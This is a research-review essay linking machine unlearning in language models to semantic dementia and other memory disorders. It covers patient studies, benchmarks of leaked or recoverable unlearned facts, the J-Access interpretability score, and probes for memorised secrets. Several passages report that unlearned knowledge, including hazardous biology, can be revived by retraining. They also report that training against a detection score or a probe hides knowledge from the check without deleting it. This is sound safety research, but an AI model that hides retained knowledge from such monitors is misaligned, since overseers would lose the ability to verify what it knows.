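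A crossover like this is less likely to arise by chance than a simple gap, so it is better evidence for the account. But it comes from 19 patients split into four small groups, and all their cases were published because they had a category impairment. Severity in the simulation was the share of connections removed, whereas in the patients it was the error rate, which already reflects any recovery. A patient with severe initial damage and a good recovery therefore counts as a mild case.

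Researchers tested four HSVE patients twice, so changes can be measured within each patient. All four regained a good deal of knowledge. The category gap shrank in the two milder patients, L.F. and J.V., and grew in the two more severe patients, R.M. and E.A. This pattern fits the simulation, but Chen and colleagues knew about the conflicting results before they ran it and were partly trying to explain them.

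### Specific facts go first

Semantic dementia shows what happens when damage continues. Hodges, Graham and Patterson (1995), in *Charting the progression in semantic dementia*, followed a patient called J.L. for two years. At the start he could list a low-normal number of animals and household items, but almost no musical instruments or dog breeds. He could still sort pictures into living and manmade things long after he began to have trouble sorting animals by size, ferocity or whether they were foreign.

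J.L. also tried to name 260 drawings on four occasions. Over time, he gave descriptions or names of similar things less often, and very broad terms or names from the wrong category more often. On the first occasion, none of his wrong-category names confused living with manmade things. By the fourth, almost half did. At one stage he called every four-legged animal a cat, a dog or a horse.

Drawings show the same decline without requiring patients to find words. Bozeat, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2003), in *A duck with four legs*, asked six patients to draw 64 things from their names, and counted how many of the features drawn by at least six of eight healthy people appeared in each drawing. On average, patients drew 53% of these features and healthy people drew 95%. The patients' drawings of manmade objects became increasingly box-like. Their drawings of animals lost distinctive features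 and gained typical animal features that were wrong for that animal, such as four legs on a duck.

Drawing a duck with extra legs is a predictable kind of mistake. In another set of drawings, Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues found in *Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory* that three patients almost never left out features shared by most things of the same broad kind, but often left out distinctive ones. When the patients added a wrong feature, it was disproportionately likely to be a widely shared one.

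Fruit is an exception to the rule that broad knowledge lasts longest. Rogers and colleagues built a network that learned to connect names, descriptions and appearances. The network represented fruit as closer to manmade objects than to animals, partly because fruits have simple shapes. They therefore predicted that patients would forget that fruit is living before they lost the narrower category of fruit and vegetables. The most severely affected patients scored at or below chance when sorting pictures of fruit as living or manmade, but made no mistakes when separating fruit and vegetables from land animals and birds. The pattern was less clear with written words, but few severely affected patients took that test.

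A fact therefore survives if it is also true of the things that the brain represents as similar. A high place in a textbook's classification is not enough to protect it. Likewise, an engineer who wants to know which facts will survive around an unlearned target should look at what the concepts that the model represents as similar to the target have in common.

### Whether retraining causes the order

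Chen and colleagues assume that people with semantic dementia cannot benefit from relearning, because the disease keeps undoing it. Jarvis, Klar and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia*, propose instead that patients relearn throughout the illness, and that this relearning causes the order in which they lose knowledge.

They trained a linear network, in which every unit's output is proportional to its input, to list the properties of things arranged in a hierarchy. Then they deleted the hidden units one by one. In some runs they retrained the network for 200 passes through the data after each deletion, and in others they did not retrain it. They also tried ReLU hidden units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. The table gives the error on the broadest and finest distinctions, relative to a network that has learned nothing.

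| Network | Retraining after each deletion | Broadest distinction | Finest distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 58% | 80% |
| Linear | 200 passes | 0% | 62.5% |
| ReLU | None | 52% | 84.5% |
| ReLU | 200 passes | 3% | 62.5% |

Retraining almost completely repaired the broad distinction but only partly repaired the fine one.

The example of a robin and a canary can show why. Both are solid, have feathers and lay eggs, and they differ only in colour. A linear network with one input unit for each bird and two hidden units can learn both lists of properties exactly. Each output is the sum of the two hidden units' contributions, so deleting one of these units at random leaves, on average, half of every output.

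The remaining unit can produce only one mixture of properties, at a strength that may differ between the birds. If the network trains on both birds equally, the mixture with the smallest squared error is the average of the two:

$$\tfrac12(\text{robin} + \text{canary}) = \left(1,\ 1,\ 1,\ \tfrac12,\ \tfrac12\right),$$

where the numbers stand for solid, feathers, eggs, red and yellow. The next table follows the network's output for "canary", and adds a case in which the robin appears twice as often during retraining.

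| Output for "canary" | Solid, feathers, eggs (each) | Red | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before damage | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One hidden unit deleted (average) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Retrained on both birds equally | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Retrained with the robin twice as often | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.29 |

Retraining restores what the birds share because that removes the most error. Their colours stay confused, however long the training lasts, because one unit cannot also represent the difference between them. When the robin is more common, the network gives the canary the robin's properties, slightly weakened. Jarvis and colleagues likewise found that when they showed half the items twice as often during retraining, the network gave the rarer items the properties of the common ones. J.L.'s habit of calling every four-legged animal a cat, a dog or a horse looks similar.

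The evidence that patients relearn is weaker. Jarvis and colleagues write that, without retraining, the network loses every level of the hierarchy at once. Yet in their results, the network made more errors on the finest distinction even without retraining, by 80% to 58%. They do not report how many units they had deleted when they measured these errors, and the size of the difference presumably depends on that.

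The network that Rogers and colleagues built lost specific knowledge first, even without retraining. Jarvis and colleagues point out that such networks depend on output thresholds. Rogers and colleagues counted a name or a drawn feature only if its unit's activity exceeded 0.5, and a distinctive property needs a more exact internal state to reach that level. A threshold seems reasonable for a spoken name, which a patient either says or doesn't, but less so for a drawing, in which a tail can shrink before it disappears.

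Damage alone can produce this order of loss, so we cannot use the order to determine whether people with semantic dementia relearn. The disagreement matters less for unlearning because engineers do retrain their models. In these simulations, retraining makes broad knowledge even safer compared with fine detail.

### What retain training should leave damaged

By analogy, training on a retain set should restore subjects whose items are easy to tell apart but leave the target's close neighbours confused with one another. If a neighbour is missing from the retain set, the model should tend to give it the properties of the similar item that appears there most often. The 19 patients also suggest that extra retain training should widen the gap between close neighbours and well-separated subjects after heavy unlearning, but narrow it after light unlearning. These predictions are inferences from the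 patients and simulations, not claims by the researchers.

Crowding is the reason to expect neighbours to stay damaged, not the help that tools received from undamaged layers. A language model may have no similar layers. The canary's colour was lost for good only because a single hidden unit remained, whereas a large language model has far more units than it needs for any one subject, and unlearning does not usually delete them. It might therefore relearn every neighbour in the retain set easily, and the damage would then show only in the neighbours left out.

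No study described here varied the retain set while keeping everything else the same, so none properly tests this forecast. The nearest evidence is the Challenger experiment by Peleg and colleagues. With their older data, RMU spared close neighbours such as Columbia, while gradient ascent with a retain term cut scores on both close neighbours and more distant topics by about three fifths. Neither result shows the extra damage to close neighbours that crowding predicts.

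The contents of the retain set may matter more, since gradient ascent did much less damage with the newer data, whose retain set included other facts about the shuttle. But the datasets differ in other ways, and NPO did not improve in the same way, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of including neighbouring facts. The repair attempts by Ko and colleagues do not isolate it either, because each failed question they added to the retain set replaced a general one.

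A better experiment would fix the forget set, the unlearning method and the size of the retain set, and vary only the share of the retain set that comes from the target's neighbours. It would then test the model on neighbours left out of every retain set, and on distant subjects. If performance on the omitted neighbours improved as that share rose, training on some neighbours would be protecting the rest. If the model instead began to confuse them with the neighbours it was trained on, its errors would resemble J.L.'s. Repeating the experiment with light and heavy unlearning, and with several amounts of retain training, would also test whether the gap narrows in one case and widens in the other.

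### Working out an erased fact

Protecting neighbouring knowledge may also make it easier to work out what the model has forgotten, because a model that has lost a specific fact but kept the general knowledge around it could infer the fact. To avoid preserving that general knowledge, engineers would have to target it too. Targeting only the general term does not remove the details. For example, image generators that no longer drew "vehicle" still drew buses.

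The patients suggest which facts a model could recover in this way. Someone who has forgotten how many legs horses and ducks have, but knows that most animals have four, will get the horse right and the duck wrong. An unlearned model should similarly guess correctly when an erased fact is typical of its kind and get exceptions wrong. A retain-only model would make the same guesses, so by the strict definition a correct guess doesn't mean that unlearning failed. It would still be a problem for an engineer who wanted to keep the fact from users.

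*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant benchmark. It tests six unlearning methods on three language models by asking about the unlearned facts both directly and indirectly. The facts came from Wikidata, a public database, and from the Harry Potter books. One fact is that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and the indirect question is on which continent he held citizenship. GPT-4o wrote the indirect questions without mentioning the hidden step (here, France), and language models then removed questions that were ambiguous or could be answered without it.

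The researchers score forgetting as

$$F = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}.$$

A model that answered 80% of the questions before and 20% after would score 75%. The table gives scores for three of the methods on four kinds of question. In a chain, such as the one about Louis Joseph, the erased fact leads to another fact. In an elimination, the model rules out the alternatives. In a reversal, it learns that a consequence is false and reasons back to what must therefore be false.

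| Model and method | Direct | Chain | Elimination | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent | 72.0% | 82.8% | 33.3% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NPO | 71.9% | 60.6% | 31.4% | 26.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 22.0% | 33.0% | 81.3% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent | 29.3% | 24.1% | 7.4% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, NPO | 28.4% | 25.3% | 4.7% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, RMU | 17.7% | 21.5% | 14.3% | 31.1% |
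| Qwen3-32B, gradient ascent | 17.6% | 34.1% | 17.6% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, NPO | 58.9% | 65.9% | 15.9% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, RMU | 50.7% | 49.4% | 29.5% | 33.6% |

If models could generally get around the missing fact, they should forget less on chains than on direct questions. There was no clear tendency across the 18 combinations of model and method, with less forgetting on chains in ten and more in eight. Elimination questions fit the prediction better, with less forgetting than on direct questions in 12 combinations and more in five. Qian and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly blocks direct retrieval and leaves the deeper relations between facts in place.

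These scores don't fully support that conclusion. A model may be able to answer an elimination question without knowing anything about the object. If the only options are red and green and the question rules out green, the answer must be red. Chain questions can also be easy to guess, because there are only a few continents and the name Louis Joseph suggests Europe. A model that has lost "France" might still answer "Europe", much as J.L. still knew that an animal was a living thing after he could no longer say whether it was foreign. The same correct answer could also mean that the model still uses the erased fact as a hidden step. A retain-only model would help separate these explanations, but the researchers compare each unlearned model only with the original.

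Wrong answers are ambiguous too, because they can result from damaged reasoning as well as lost facts. After gradient ascent, all three models lost more on reversals than on direct questions, as one would expect if the method had damaged their reasoning. PALU, a method that flattens the model's predictions at selected points, scored 93.0% for forgetting in one of the Llama tests but halved the model's score on a separate set of hard reasoning problems. Accuracy sometimes rose. A method that shifts the model's attention away from words in the forget set made Llama about 55% more accurate than before on questions that apply a general rule to a case. Unlearning presumably didn't teach the model those facts, so its accuracy on indirect questions must depend on more than which facts it has stored.

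Attempts to recover the target itself support the forecast more strongly. Qian and colleagues tried three ways of recovering answers that the unlearned models had stopped giving, and answers to indirect questions were easier to recover than answers to direct ones in 40 of 54 comparisons. But this may again partly reflect how easy the indirect answers are to guess.

The forecast is about whether other facts lead back to the erased one, but most of the benchmark tests the reverse, whether the erased fact still works as a step towards another answer. Qian and colleagues mention work on "deep unlearning", which tests whether a model can deduce the target from facts it has kept. A model that has unlearned who someone's uncle is can still deduce it if it retains who the person's mother is and who her brother is. To prevent this, an engineer would have to remove at least one of those supporting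 facts, deliberately causing some collateral damage.

This kind of deduction needs particular supporting facts, whereas the patients fill gaps with whatever is typical. Researchers could test whether a model also does this by making it forget that robins and platypuses lay eggs, while preserving a wide range of other facts about birds and mammals. If general knowledge fills the gap, the model will still answer that robins lay eggs, but will say that platypuses give birth to live young.

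## Knowledge that is lost and knowledge that cannot be reached

If a model still answers that robins lay eggs after unlearning, it may have inferred this from other birds, or it may never have lost the fact. If it gives no answer, the fact may still be stored in the model. Neurologists face the same ambiguity when a patient answers "don't know". The disease may have destroyed the knowledge (a storage deficit) or only blocked access to it (an access deficit).

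### Signs at the bedside

In 1979 Warrington and Shallice proposed signs for distinguishing lost knowledge from knowledge that cannot be reached, and in 1984 they applied them to J.B.R. Warrington and McCarthy (1983), in *Category Specific Access Dysphasia*, added evidence from the pace of testing. The table lists the signs in their usual form.

| Sign | Storage deficit | Access deficit |
|---|---|---|
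| Repeating the test | The same items fail | Different items fail |
| Word frequency | Rare words fail more often | Frequency matters little |
| A cue, such as a word's first sound | Does not help | Often helps |
| Longer pauses between questions | Do not help | Help |
| General and specific knowledge | Specific knowledge goes first | No fixed order |

By these signs, J.B.R. had a storage deficit. He tried to identify the same 40 drawings twice in one day and scored 68% both times. Warrington and Shallice report a consistency coefficient of 0.61, where the maximum is 0.71. This means that about 36 drawings had the same result both times, compared with about 22 expected by chance. S.B.Y. repeated the test after ten days, and about 31 of his 40 results matched, compared with 20 expected by chance. But when J.B.R. heard the names instead of seeing the drawings, only about 28 results matched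 those for the drawings, compared with 24 expected by chance.

Word frequency also affected the patients' scores. J.B.R. defined about nine in ten common words and about two thirds of rarer ones. S.B.Y. showed a difference only for concrete words, scoring 76% on common ones and 50% on rarer ones. General knowledge survived better than specific knowledge. J.B.R. could define only 8% of the names of living things on one list, but he knew the broad category for 90% of them. On another list, the figures were 15% and 50%.

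This diagnosis is least certain for the knowledge J.B.R. had lost. He failed on almost every living thing, so there was too little variation to measure whether he failed on the same ones each time. Warrington and Shallice acknowledge that their argument strictly applies only to objects, the category he had mostly kept.

Warrington and McCarthy concluded that V.E.R., who understood the names of foods, animals and plants better than those of objects, mainly had trouble reaching the meanings of words. After a major stroke in the left half of her brain, she seemed unable to follow even the simplest spoken instructions, and only matching tests revealed what she could understand. They based their conclusion on how consistent her answers were and how the pace of testing affected them. They suggest that the system had become refractory, or temporarily unresponsive after use, for some categories but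 not others. A category-specific impairment therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the patient has lost knowledge of the category.

Clinicians still use cues in this way. According to *Semantic dementia*, a person with Alzheimer's disease may find a word after hearing its first syllable or seeing it among three choices, but someone with semantic dementia will not. *The semantic storage loss score* combines cues with a check for consistency. If a patient cannot name a picture of an ostrich, the examiner supplies the sound "os". A patient who has lost the concept should still be unable to name the picture or match the word "ostrich" to it.

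### Doubts about the signs

In *On the distinction between deficits of access and deficits of storage*, Rapp and Caramazza (1993) accept that the distinction could be useful but call the reported evidence "far from compelling". They argue that no one can classify a patient from the signs of each deficit without a theory of how people store and retrieve knowledge.

Consistency shows why a theory is needed. Suppose that a patient has some probability $p$ of succeeding on each item, that $p$ differs between items, and that luck on one test does not affect the next. The correlation between the results of two tests is then

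$$\phi = \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of $p$. If a patient always succeeds on half the items and never on the rest, $\phi$ is 1. If he has an even chance on every item, $\phi$ is 0, though his score is still 50%. J.B.R.'s two attempts at the drawings give about 0.77. But a disease that slightly weakened every stored item could produce the even chances, and a cut in the only path to half of the items could produce the perfect consistency. The statistic measures how much the items differ, and only a theory can connect that to storage or access.

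The signs don't always occur together either. *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* describes three patients who failed on the same specific items in naming and matching, as expected of a storage deficit. But they also became much worse at naming things they still knew when the examiners showed the photographs for 20 milliseconds instead of 300. The researchers take this as a sign of an access deficit. A weakened memory might also need a longer look, so storage damage alone could explain both results.

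In 2002, Gotts and Plaut proposed a theory of access and storage deficits based on a simulated network. Connections between brain cells weaken briefly after use, and certain brain chemicals normally limit this weakening. In their account, damage to that chemical system causes access deficits, and loss of the connections themselves causes storage deficits.

A simple example shows why the signs of an access deficit would then occur together. Suppose that using a connection cuts its strength to 40%, that half of the missing strength returns every two seconds, and that a correct answer needs 80%. After two seconds the connection is at 70% and the patient fails, but after ten seconds it is at 98% and he succeeds. Failure depends on what the examiner has just asked, so the patient fails different items on different occasions. If the connections are lost, a pause does not restore them, so he keeps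 failing the same items.

This answers the complaint that the signs lack a theory, and it allows for patients with both kinds of damage, who would show mixed signs. But it does not cover every access deficit. *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* describes stroke patients who still have the knowledge but cannot reliably select what a task requires. Cues help them, and they fail on different items from one task to the next. *Evaluating semantic control with transcranial magnetic stimulation* identifies four main theories of access deficits and finds that none explains all the symptoms.

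### Trying the signs on models

Applying these signs to unlearned models extends the neurologists' work, and most of the signs need adjusting. A language model that always picks the most probable next word gives the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt. Its $p$ is 0 or 1 for every question, so it will look perfectly consistent even if the knowledge is still there but cannot be reached. A better test would vary the wording and check whether the model fails on the same facts each time. Peleg and colleagues counted a fact as known if any wording worked, which detects surviving knowledge but doesn't show how often some wordings work and others don't.

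Few unlearning studies have tested the effect of frequency. The TOFU benchmark has the same number of questions about each of its invented authors, so it can't be used to compare common authors with rare ones. The closest result comes from image generators, where erasing one concept often harmed other, weakly learned concepts such as the oboe.

Pausing between questions should have no effect, because a model's weights do not change from one question to the next. Earlier questions in the same prompt can still interfere with later ones, but waiting would not undo this. Hu and colleagues found such interference when they put a forbidden question beside a harmless one.

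Researchers have tested cues more often, but the results can mislead. A multiple-choice question shows the model the right answer, just as an examiner might give a patient three words to choose from. After RMU, Zephyr still did little better than guessing on such questions about hazardous biology. This looks like a storage deficit, but RMU disrupts the model's internal states whenever hazardous terms appear. The answer options contain such terms, so the cue itself may cause the failure.

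The survival of general knowledge doesn't settle whether specific knowledge is lost or cannot be reached either, because a model trained only on the retained data would also know general facts and lack specific ones. The image generators that no longer drew "vehicle" but still drew buses had the reverse pattern, which suggests an access deficit.

### Reading names in the middle layers

Neurologists have to infer from a patient's answers whether knowledge survives, whereas researchers can look for it inside a model. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces J-Access, which measures how often a forgotten name is available in a model's middle layers even though the model does not output it.

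A language model produces its next word by multiplying the hidden state of its last layer by a matrix $W$, which gives a score to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Applying $W$ directly to a middle layer is unreliable because that layer may represent the same word differently, and unlearning may change the representation further. Song and colleagues therefore use the Jacobian lens, a method that first estimates what the later layers would do to the state. If $h_\ell$ is the state at layer $\ell$ and $h_T$ is the state at a later layer $T$, the lens computes

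$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_\ell}\right], \qquad z = W\,\text{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ records how small changes at layer $\ell$ affect layer $T$, averaged over ordinary text and over the current and later positions in it. Norm is the rescaling the model usually applies before it predicts a word, and $z$ contains the resulting scores for the whole vocabulary.

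The researchers asked questions about TOFU's invented authors, each referring to one author without giving the name. They excluded questions where the model output the name. For the rest, they counted a hit if any part of the name ranked among the top ten entries at any of the chosen middle-to-late layers and text positions.

Even a model that has never heard of an author will sometimes produce a hit, for instance when part of the name is common. Song and colleagues correct for this with a retain-only model. If $A$ is the share of hits in the unlearned model, then

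$$\text{J-Access} = \frac{A - A_{\text{retain-only}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{retain-only}}},$$

with all three shares measured on the same questions. For example, shares of 50% for the unlearned model, 60% for the original and 20% for the retain-only model would give 0.75. A score of 1 means that the names are as accessible as before unlearning, and 0 means that they are no more accessible than in a model that never learned them.

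Song and colleagues scored 398 publicly released models that had each unlearned a tenth of the authors using one of eight methods. Four of the method names are new to this report. GradDiff is gradient ascent with a retain term. IdkNLL trains the model to reply that it doesn't know, IdkDPO trains it to prefer such a reply to the original answer, and AltPO trains it to prefer a different answer.

| Method | Models above the retain-only level | Significantly above | Median J-Access |
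|---|---|---|---|
| IdkNLL | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| UNDIAL | 100% | 96% | 0.88 |
| RMU | 83% | 67% | 0.88 |
| AltPO | 85% | 67% | 0.75 |
| SimNPO | 98% | 88% | 0.62 |
| GradDiff | 85% | 68% | 0.62 |
| IdkDPO | 87% | 78% | 0.59 |
| NPO | 46% | 26% | 0.00 |
| All 398 models | 85% | 73% | 0.69 |

In 85% of the unlearned models, the name was more accessible than in the retain-only model. IdkNLL, which trains a model to say it doesn't know, typically left names as accessible as before, while more than half of the NPO models were at or below the retain-only level. Accessibility also varied widely among models unlearned with the same method, even when they did about equally well on the usual tests of forgetting. The settings of a particular run therefore matter as well as the method.

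Several checks suggest that the J-Access score measures something real. The signal disappeared for similar invented authors the model had never seen, exceeded the rate for matched decoy names, and stayed stable when the researchers recalculated the lens after unlearning. Models with higher J-Access also tended to have shallower deletion according to the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), which transplants internal states to test whether they still carry the target knowledge (rank correlation of −0.72).

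The main score, however, tests for an author's name, not for facts about the author. A model could still link a description to a name but lose the author's birthplace. The 398 models also include many trial settings, so the 85% does not estimate how often a carefully tuned model avoids revealing what it was meant to forget.

### Forecasting recovery

If the knowledge is still close to the output, a little training should bring it back. Song and colleagues tested this by training some of the unlearned models on questions about a subset of the forgotten authors, then asking about the rest. They gave the retain-only model the same training so they could subtract any improvement due to new learning or better guessing.

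They counted a fact as revived if the model's answer contained too few of the right words before this training and, after it, at least half as many as the original model's answer. They also measured how many training steps a model needed to give the correct answers half the probability the original model gave them.

| Comparison with J-Access before retraining | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Share of facts revived | +0.35 |
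| The same, adjusted for forgetting and general ability | +0.33 |
| The same, within each unlearning method | +0.45 |
| The same, within methods, using words from the answers as well as names | +0.71 |
| Steps needed to recover | −0.70 |
| Models that passed the usual test of forgetting | +0.18 |

J-Access predicted the speed of recovery better than its extent. Including words from the answers improved the prediction considerably, as expected if names are only part of the knowledge. The weak correlation in the last row is a problem for practical use, because that row covers the models an engineer would consider releasing.

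J-Access did not predict which individual facts would come back after retraining. Song and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen fact that came back had scored higher beforehand than a randomly chosen fact that did not. Guessing would give 0.5, and the version of J-Access they had committed to in advance scored 0.504. The other measures also did poorly. The best of them, the probability the model gave to the right answer before retraining, scored 0.582. Adding J-Access to the other measures improved the result by only 0.0002.

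### Training against the score

Song and colleagues tried to make forgetting more durable by adding J-Access to the training objective. They used three random starts for each of three penalty strengths and compared the results with other unlearned models. In the table, a higher deletion depth (UDS) means less of the target knowledge can still affect the output.

| Model | J-Access | Deletion depth | General ability | Facts revived |
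|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 28.3% |
| Penalty of 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 34.7% |
| Penalty of 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 38.7% |
| GradDiff, shallow deletion | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 80.0% |
| GradDiff, deep deletion | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 2.5% |
| RMU, shallow deletion | 0.59 | 0.17 | not given | 69.5% |
| RMU, deep deletion | 0.05 | 0.99 | not given | 0.0% |

The penalty lowered the score, but it did not make deletion deeper, and more facts came back after retraining. Song and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to keep the knowledge in a way the measurement did not detect. The changes are modest and based on few runs, but they are the opposite of what the engineer would want.

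The other models show that a low score can reflect real deletion when nobody has trained for it. With the right settings, GradDiff removed almost everything the tests could find and kept more general ability than the shallow version. RMU's results also ranged from very shallow to very deep. This variation may be one reason classifiers found almost no hazardous knowledge in Zephyr after an early version of RMU, whereas names were still accessible in the typical RMU model in this collection.

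In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) found another way that training against a measurement can spoil it. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden states, to tell memorised text from unmemorised paraphrases. They then trained Pythia-70M, a small model, to make the two kinds of text look alike to the probe. A new probe, trained afterwards, misclassified every test passage at the deepest layer. Reversing its answers would make them all correct, so its 0% accuracy does not show that the information was erased.

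### A secret the model no longer repeats

Rupa and Andy also tested whether suppressing a memory removes it. They trained a four-layer model with about 810,000 weights to complete a sentence containing a secret number, then traced the recall to one of the model's 32 attention heads. Editing that head cut the probability of the secret from 1 to about 0.0001, but a probe still identified the memorised text with 100% accuracy.

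The test was too easy to establish a pure access deficit, although the result looks like one. Because the model held only one secret, the probe could succeed by recognising the particular sentence, and Rupa and Andy acknowledge that this makes a perfect score almost inevitable. The edit also ruined the model's ability to predict other text, but a gentler version stopped the model from producing the secret without that damage and left the probe just as accurate.

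A model with nine secrets allowed a fairer test, because the researchers could train the probe on some memorised sentences and test it on another. They rewrote the weights that held the secrets using a published editing method, and recall fell from 98% to less than 0.01%, but the probe still scored 100%. In another experiment, they trained the model to imitate one that had never memorised the secrets. The trained model stopped reciting them and predicted ordinary text as well as before, but the probe scored 92% on it, compared with at most 66% on the model that had never memorised them.

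The probe detects whether the model has memorised a text, but it does not extract the secret itself. A person can likewise recognise a poem he once learned without being able to recite it. In Pythia-70M, the researchers removed the direction in one layer's hidden states that the probe relied on, and the model still recited the memorised text almost as well as before. Either the sign of memorisation or the ability to recite can therefore exist without the other, and a successful probe does not prove that anyone could recover the secret.

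Part of the signal also does not come from memory. A Pythia-70M with random weights still produced nearly three fifths of the average effect, mostly in the early layers. A high probe score after unlearning is better evidence that the knowledge remains when a model that never learned the material scores much lower, as in the nine-secret experiment.

### One blocked route or many damaged facts

An access deficit is the better diagnosis for most of the 398 models. The names remained closer to the output than in a retain-only model, and models where they were closest tended to recover fastest. But many of the NPO models, and the deepest versions of GradDiff and RMU, look more like storage deficits. All these models learned about invented authors from a small set of questions, and knowledge repeated thousands of times in ordinary text might behave differently.

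If the diagnosis is right, V.E.R. is a better guide than J.B.R. to what remains in a typical unlearned model. Her trouble affected a whole category of words that she apparently still knew. By analogy, unlearning may block a retrieval route that many forgotten facts share, while leaving the facts largely intact.

Song and colleagues favour this explanation for their failure to predict which facts would return. If one route serves all the forgotten authors, J-Access measures how badly that route is blocked, and retraining on a few authors reopens it for the rest. The order in which facts return would then depend mostly on the details of the retraining, so measuring each fact beforehand would do little to predict it. The recovery of facts about authors left out of the retraining supports this explanation more directly, since separately damaged facts would have no obvious reason to return together.

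Noise could also explain the failure. Suppose each fact leaves a trace, the strength of traces varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the traces of facts that return are stronger by 1 on average. If measuring a trace adds random error with a standard deviation of 5, the AUROC is only about 0.56. Averaging over 100 facts cuts the standard deviation of the error to 0.5, so the same measurement could still rank whole models quite well. The error would have to be much larger to explain an AUROC as low as 0.504, but chance could also have hidden a small effect.

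Warrington and Shallice's test of consistency could help decide between these explanations. Researchers could retrain copies of one unlearned model on different groups of forgotten authors, then ask each copy about the same remaining authors. If every copy recovered the same facts, each fact would probably have its own surviving trace, which a better measurement might detect in advance. If the copies recovered similar numbers of facts but different ones, a shared route would be more likely.

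## Why a little relearning restores what was not retrained

When researchers retrained unlearned models on some of TOFU's forgotten authors, the models also recovered facts about other forgotten authors. Scientists simulating memory in tiny networks saw the same effect in the 1980s and worked out why it happens. Their explanation implies that unlearning will be fragile whenever the forgotten facts share connections.

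### Ten reminders for a hundred memories

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, taught a small network 100 associations, each linking one random string of ten ones and zeros to another. After the network had learned them all, they taught it five new pairs without rehearsing the old ones, which damaged its memory of the originals. They then retrained it on 50 of the originals and measured its errors on the other 50. Over the first few passes, performance on the other 50 improved almost as much as on the retrained 50. The result was similar when they retrained the network on only ten pairs and tested the other 90.

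The pairs were random, so the ten retrained pairs could not teach the network anything about the other 90. Hinton and Plaut compare the network to a camera that someone has moved and refocused. A photographer who retakes an old picture can compare the blurred version with the sharp one and work out a correction that will sharpen any other picture from the same camera. Learning the five new pairs had shifted all the network's weights, and retraining on a few old pairs undid much of that shift.

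The fast weights in the title are a second set of connection strengths that change quickly and then fade, which lets a network temporarily restore old memories without losing new ones. Hinton and Plaut point out that the spread of recovery also happens with ordinary weights, so it doesn't depend on fast ones.

### How one memory repairs another

In a network with two input units and one output unit, many combinations of the two weights give the right output for a particular input. On a graph with one weight on each axis, these combinations form a straight line. A second input-output association has its own line, and only the point where the lines cross satisfies both. When the network has learned both associations, its weights are at this point. If a random disturbance then moves them to some point on a circle around it, a little retraining on the first association moves them straight towards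 the first line. From most points on the circle, this also brings them closer to the second line.

To work out how much closer, let $a$ and $b$ be the two input patterns, $\varphi$ the angle between them (at most 90°), and $g$ the disturbance to the weights. The output errors are then $g\cdot a$ and $g\cdot b$. Retraining on $a$ moves the weights along $a$, in whichever direction reduces its error. If the two errors have the same sign, this step also reduces the error for $b$, by $\cos\varphi$ times the reduction from an equally long step along $b$. If the signs differ, the step increases the error for $b$ by that amount.

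The signs differ only when $g$ points into one of two wedges, each of angle $\varphi$, out of a full circle of $2\pi$. The probability of this is $\varphi/\pi$, so the average benefit to $b$, relative to training on $b$ itself, is

$$\cos\varphi\left[\left(1-\frac{\varphi}{\pi}\right)-\frac{\varphi}{\pi}\right]=\cos\varphi\left(1-\frac{2\varphi}{\pi}\right).$$

Two random strings of ones and zeros typically share half of their ones, so the angle between them is 60°. The errors then have the same sign two thirds of the time, and the average benefit is $\tfrac12\times\tfrac13=\tfrac16$.

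Hinton and Plaut's analysis gives $\cos^2\varphi$, or 1/4 at 60°. We get 1/6 if we calculate the relative benefit for each possible disturbance and then average. Their figure is higher because it averages the improvements first and then divides, which gives more weight to disturbances that did a lot of damage to $b$, and the signs agree more often in those cases. The 1/4 figure is more useful for predicting how much a whole set of memories will recover.

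Retraining one association does little for the others, but the effects of retraining many add up. If the network retrains on 50 of 100 associations, each untrained one gains $50\times\tfrac14=12.5$ units of improvement. Each retrained one gains 1 unit from its own training and $49\times\tfrac14$ from the others, or 13.25 in all. The untrained associations therefore improve 94% as fast at the start, which Hinton and Plaut say agrees well with their simulations of networks without hidden units. If the network retrains on only ten, the untrained associations improve 77% as fast.

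In the earlier example, the robin and the canary share three of their four properties, so $\cos\varphi$ is 3/4. If random damage affects both, a step of retraining on the canary repairs the robin, on average, 9/16 as much as the same step on the robin itself, while a step on the hammer repairs the robin 1/12 as much. The overlap that spreads damage from the robin to the canary also spreads repair between them. By analogy, the unlearning targets that cause the most collateral damage may also be the easiest to restore.

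### Practising something unrelated

Even training on material from outside the original set can improve performance on that set. In *Unicycling Helps Your French*, Harvey and Stone (1995) used a network of the same size and again damaged its memory of 100 pairs by teaching it five new ones. They then trained it on five more new pairs. After one pass, performance on the original 100 had improved in 241 of 380 runs (63.4%), but by the end of the fifth pass the share had dropped below half. When they damaged the network with random noise instead, 65.3% of runs improved after the first pass, and the share stayed above half for all 50 passes.

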